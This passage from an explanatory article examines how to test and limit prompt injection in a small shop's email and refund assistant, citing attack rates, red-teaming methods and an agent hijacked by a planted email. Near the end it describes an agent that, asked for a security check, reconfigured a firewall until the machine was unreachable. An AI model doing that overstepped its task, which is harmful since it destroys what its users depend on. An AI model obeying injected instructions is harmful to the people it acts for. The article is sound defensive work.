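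The next problem to fix is the lethal trifecta, which is still in place because none of the four changes restricts `read_email` or `send_email`. Under David C's rule, the program would let the assistant read only the selected customer's conversation and reply only to that customer. The attack path would remain, but an attacker could use it only to obtain their own correspondence. The shop would lose the morning summary of the whole inbox, or have to produce it in a separate session with no sending tools.

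### Testing one part at a time

A redesign on paper needs testing, preferably with a dummy payment account and invented customers. The developer should run the attacks on the full assistant, then repeat them with one component removed at a time. Adding each component to the bare loop on its own also helps, because a component's effect can depend on what else is present, as it did with the browser actions in Chiang and colleagues' experiment.

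Anthropic's tests come close to an experiment of this kind. In July, the first version of Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks, with thinking enabled and without prompt-injection probes. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.68 per cent, and the attacker had succeeded at least once in 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 13. By then the tests included classifiers that redirect some requests to an older model, and that model answered 57 per cent of the requests sent to Opus 5. No requests to Claude Sonnet 5 were redirected, and its rate barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.3 per cent. The classifiers, which were meant to prevent misuse, therefore seem to have made the whole system easier to hijack, and testing the model alone couldn't have revealed this.

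Removing parts separately also tests whether two defences fail on different attacks. Anthropic describes the probes and the action classifier in auto mode as failing independently. If each missed 10 per cent of attacks, 1 per cent would get past both if their failures were independent (0.1 × 0.1), but 10 per cent would if they missed the same attacks. The published browser tests switch the two on and off together, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

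Scoring each stage separately shows where an attack stopped. For a planted note, the developer would record whether the assistant saved it, whether a later session loaded it, whether the model proposed the harmful action, and whether the program allowed it. If every attack fails because the assistant never saves the note, the attacks have not tested the labels, so the developer should put the note in memory directly and run the later session again.

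The attacker should know about the defences and have time to adapt. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to write injections against its browser agent. The model tried each injection on a simulated copy of the agent and was given the agent's reasoning to study before the next try. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant model. A small shop can't build this, but it can hire a tester, explain how the filter and the labels work, and pay for several days of attempts.

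The results should give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios breached at least once, because one can fall while the other rises. In Anthropic's July coding tests, adding probes to Claude Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent but raised the number of breached scenarios from 8 to 11. Differences this small may be chance, but reporting only one of the figures would be misleading. The number of attempts also matters, because even if every attack fails, it takes about 300 independent attempts to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 per cent.

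Testers should also record the settings each test actually used. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default had changed. Against the stronger version of Shade, Sonnet 5's failure rate was 19.47 per cent with thinking and 40.30 per cent without it, so a wrong label can hide a large difference.

Finally, the shop should also test every version on the same ordinary requests, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass the attack tests. To measure how much usefulness the redesign loses, the shop could replay 100 old customer messages through the original and redesigned assistants and count how many each handles correctly without help.

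### Can a robust model replace careful design?

Restrictions make an agent less useful every day, even if no attack ever succeeds. As models become harder to hijack, a developer may reasonably ask whether the restrictions are still worth keeping. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The case for relying on the model has become much stronger since 2025. In the September browser tests, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.28 per cent of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

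David C and OpenAI were more cautious in December 2025, before these models existed. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and wants developers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". But it puts more faith in training than David C does, and hopes that users will eventually trust its agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague.

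The positions differ mainly on how much usefulness to give up for protection against attacks that may be rare. A near-zero attack success rate is consistent with the view that no guarantee is possible, and Anthropic doesn't rely on the model alone. It always runs probes in its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, and says any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need.

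Some invented numbers for the shop help to show what the answer depends on. Suppose it receives 100 independent hostile emails a year and has £20,000 in its account. Without a limit on refunds, the first successful attack empties the account. With a limit, each success costs £200. The expected yearly losses are:

| | 0.1% of attacks succeed | 50% of attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | about £1,900 | £20,000 |
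| £200 limit | £20 | £10,000 |

With these figures, a robust model reduces the expected loss more than the limit does, and the two together work far better than either alone. The shop knows its limit, because the owner chose it, but can't be sure which column it is in. Opus 5 failed 0.4 per cent of the time with one attempt on Gray Swan's September benchmark, but nearly always against the stronger Shade. Relying on the model seems reasonable for drafts that an employee will read anyway. For an action that could force the shop to close, even a very low measured failure rate is a poor substitute for a limit in code.

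### What the review can't find

The questions are about attackers, but an agent can do damage without one. Deng and colleagues describe an agent that responded to a basic request for a security check by changing firewall settings and restarting services until nobody could reach the machine. Each step looked justifiable on its own. The review would show that the agent had the authority to do this, but not that it was likely to.

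The review also cannot detect a plausible lie. A customer who falsely reports a cracked kettle uses the refund process exactly as the shop intended. A review that starts by trusting the model, as Deng and colleagues' does, does not cover flaws in the model's weights either.

The answers can also go out of date. A supplier may change a tool, or a provider may update a model, without the shop's developer doing anything. The developer should repeat the relevant questions after any such change, and record each component's version so that changes are easier to notice.

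A diagram of the software also leaves out how people will respond to a new restriction. After the shop drops `read_page`, an employee who needs help with a long descaling guide may paste it into the chat window. The guide then enters the context as part of the employee's own request, where the filter doesn't look for outside text, and this reopens a path the shop thought it had closed. A separate box for pasted material, labelled as outside text, would help if employees used it. The developer would probably learn more from watching the staff work for a morning than from studying the diagram again.
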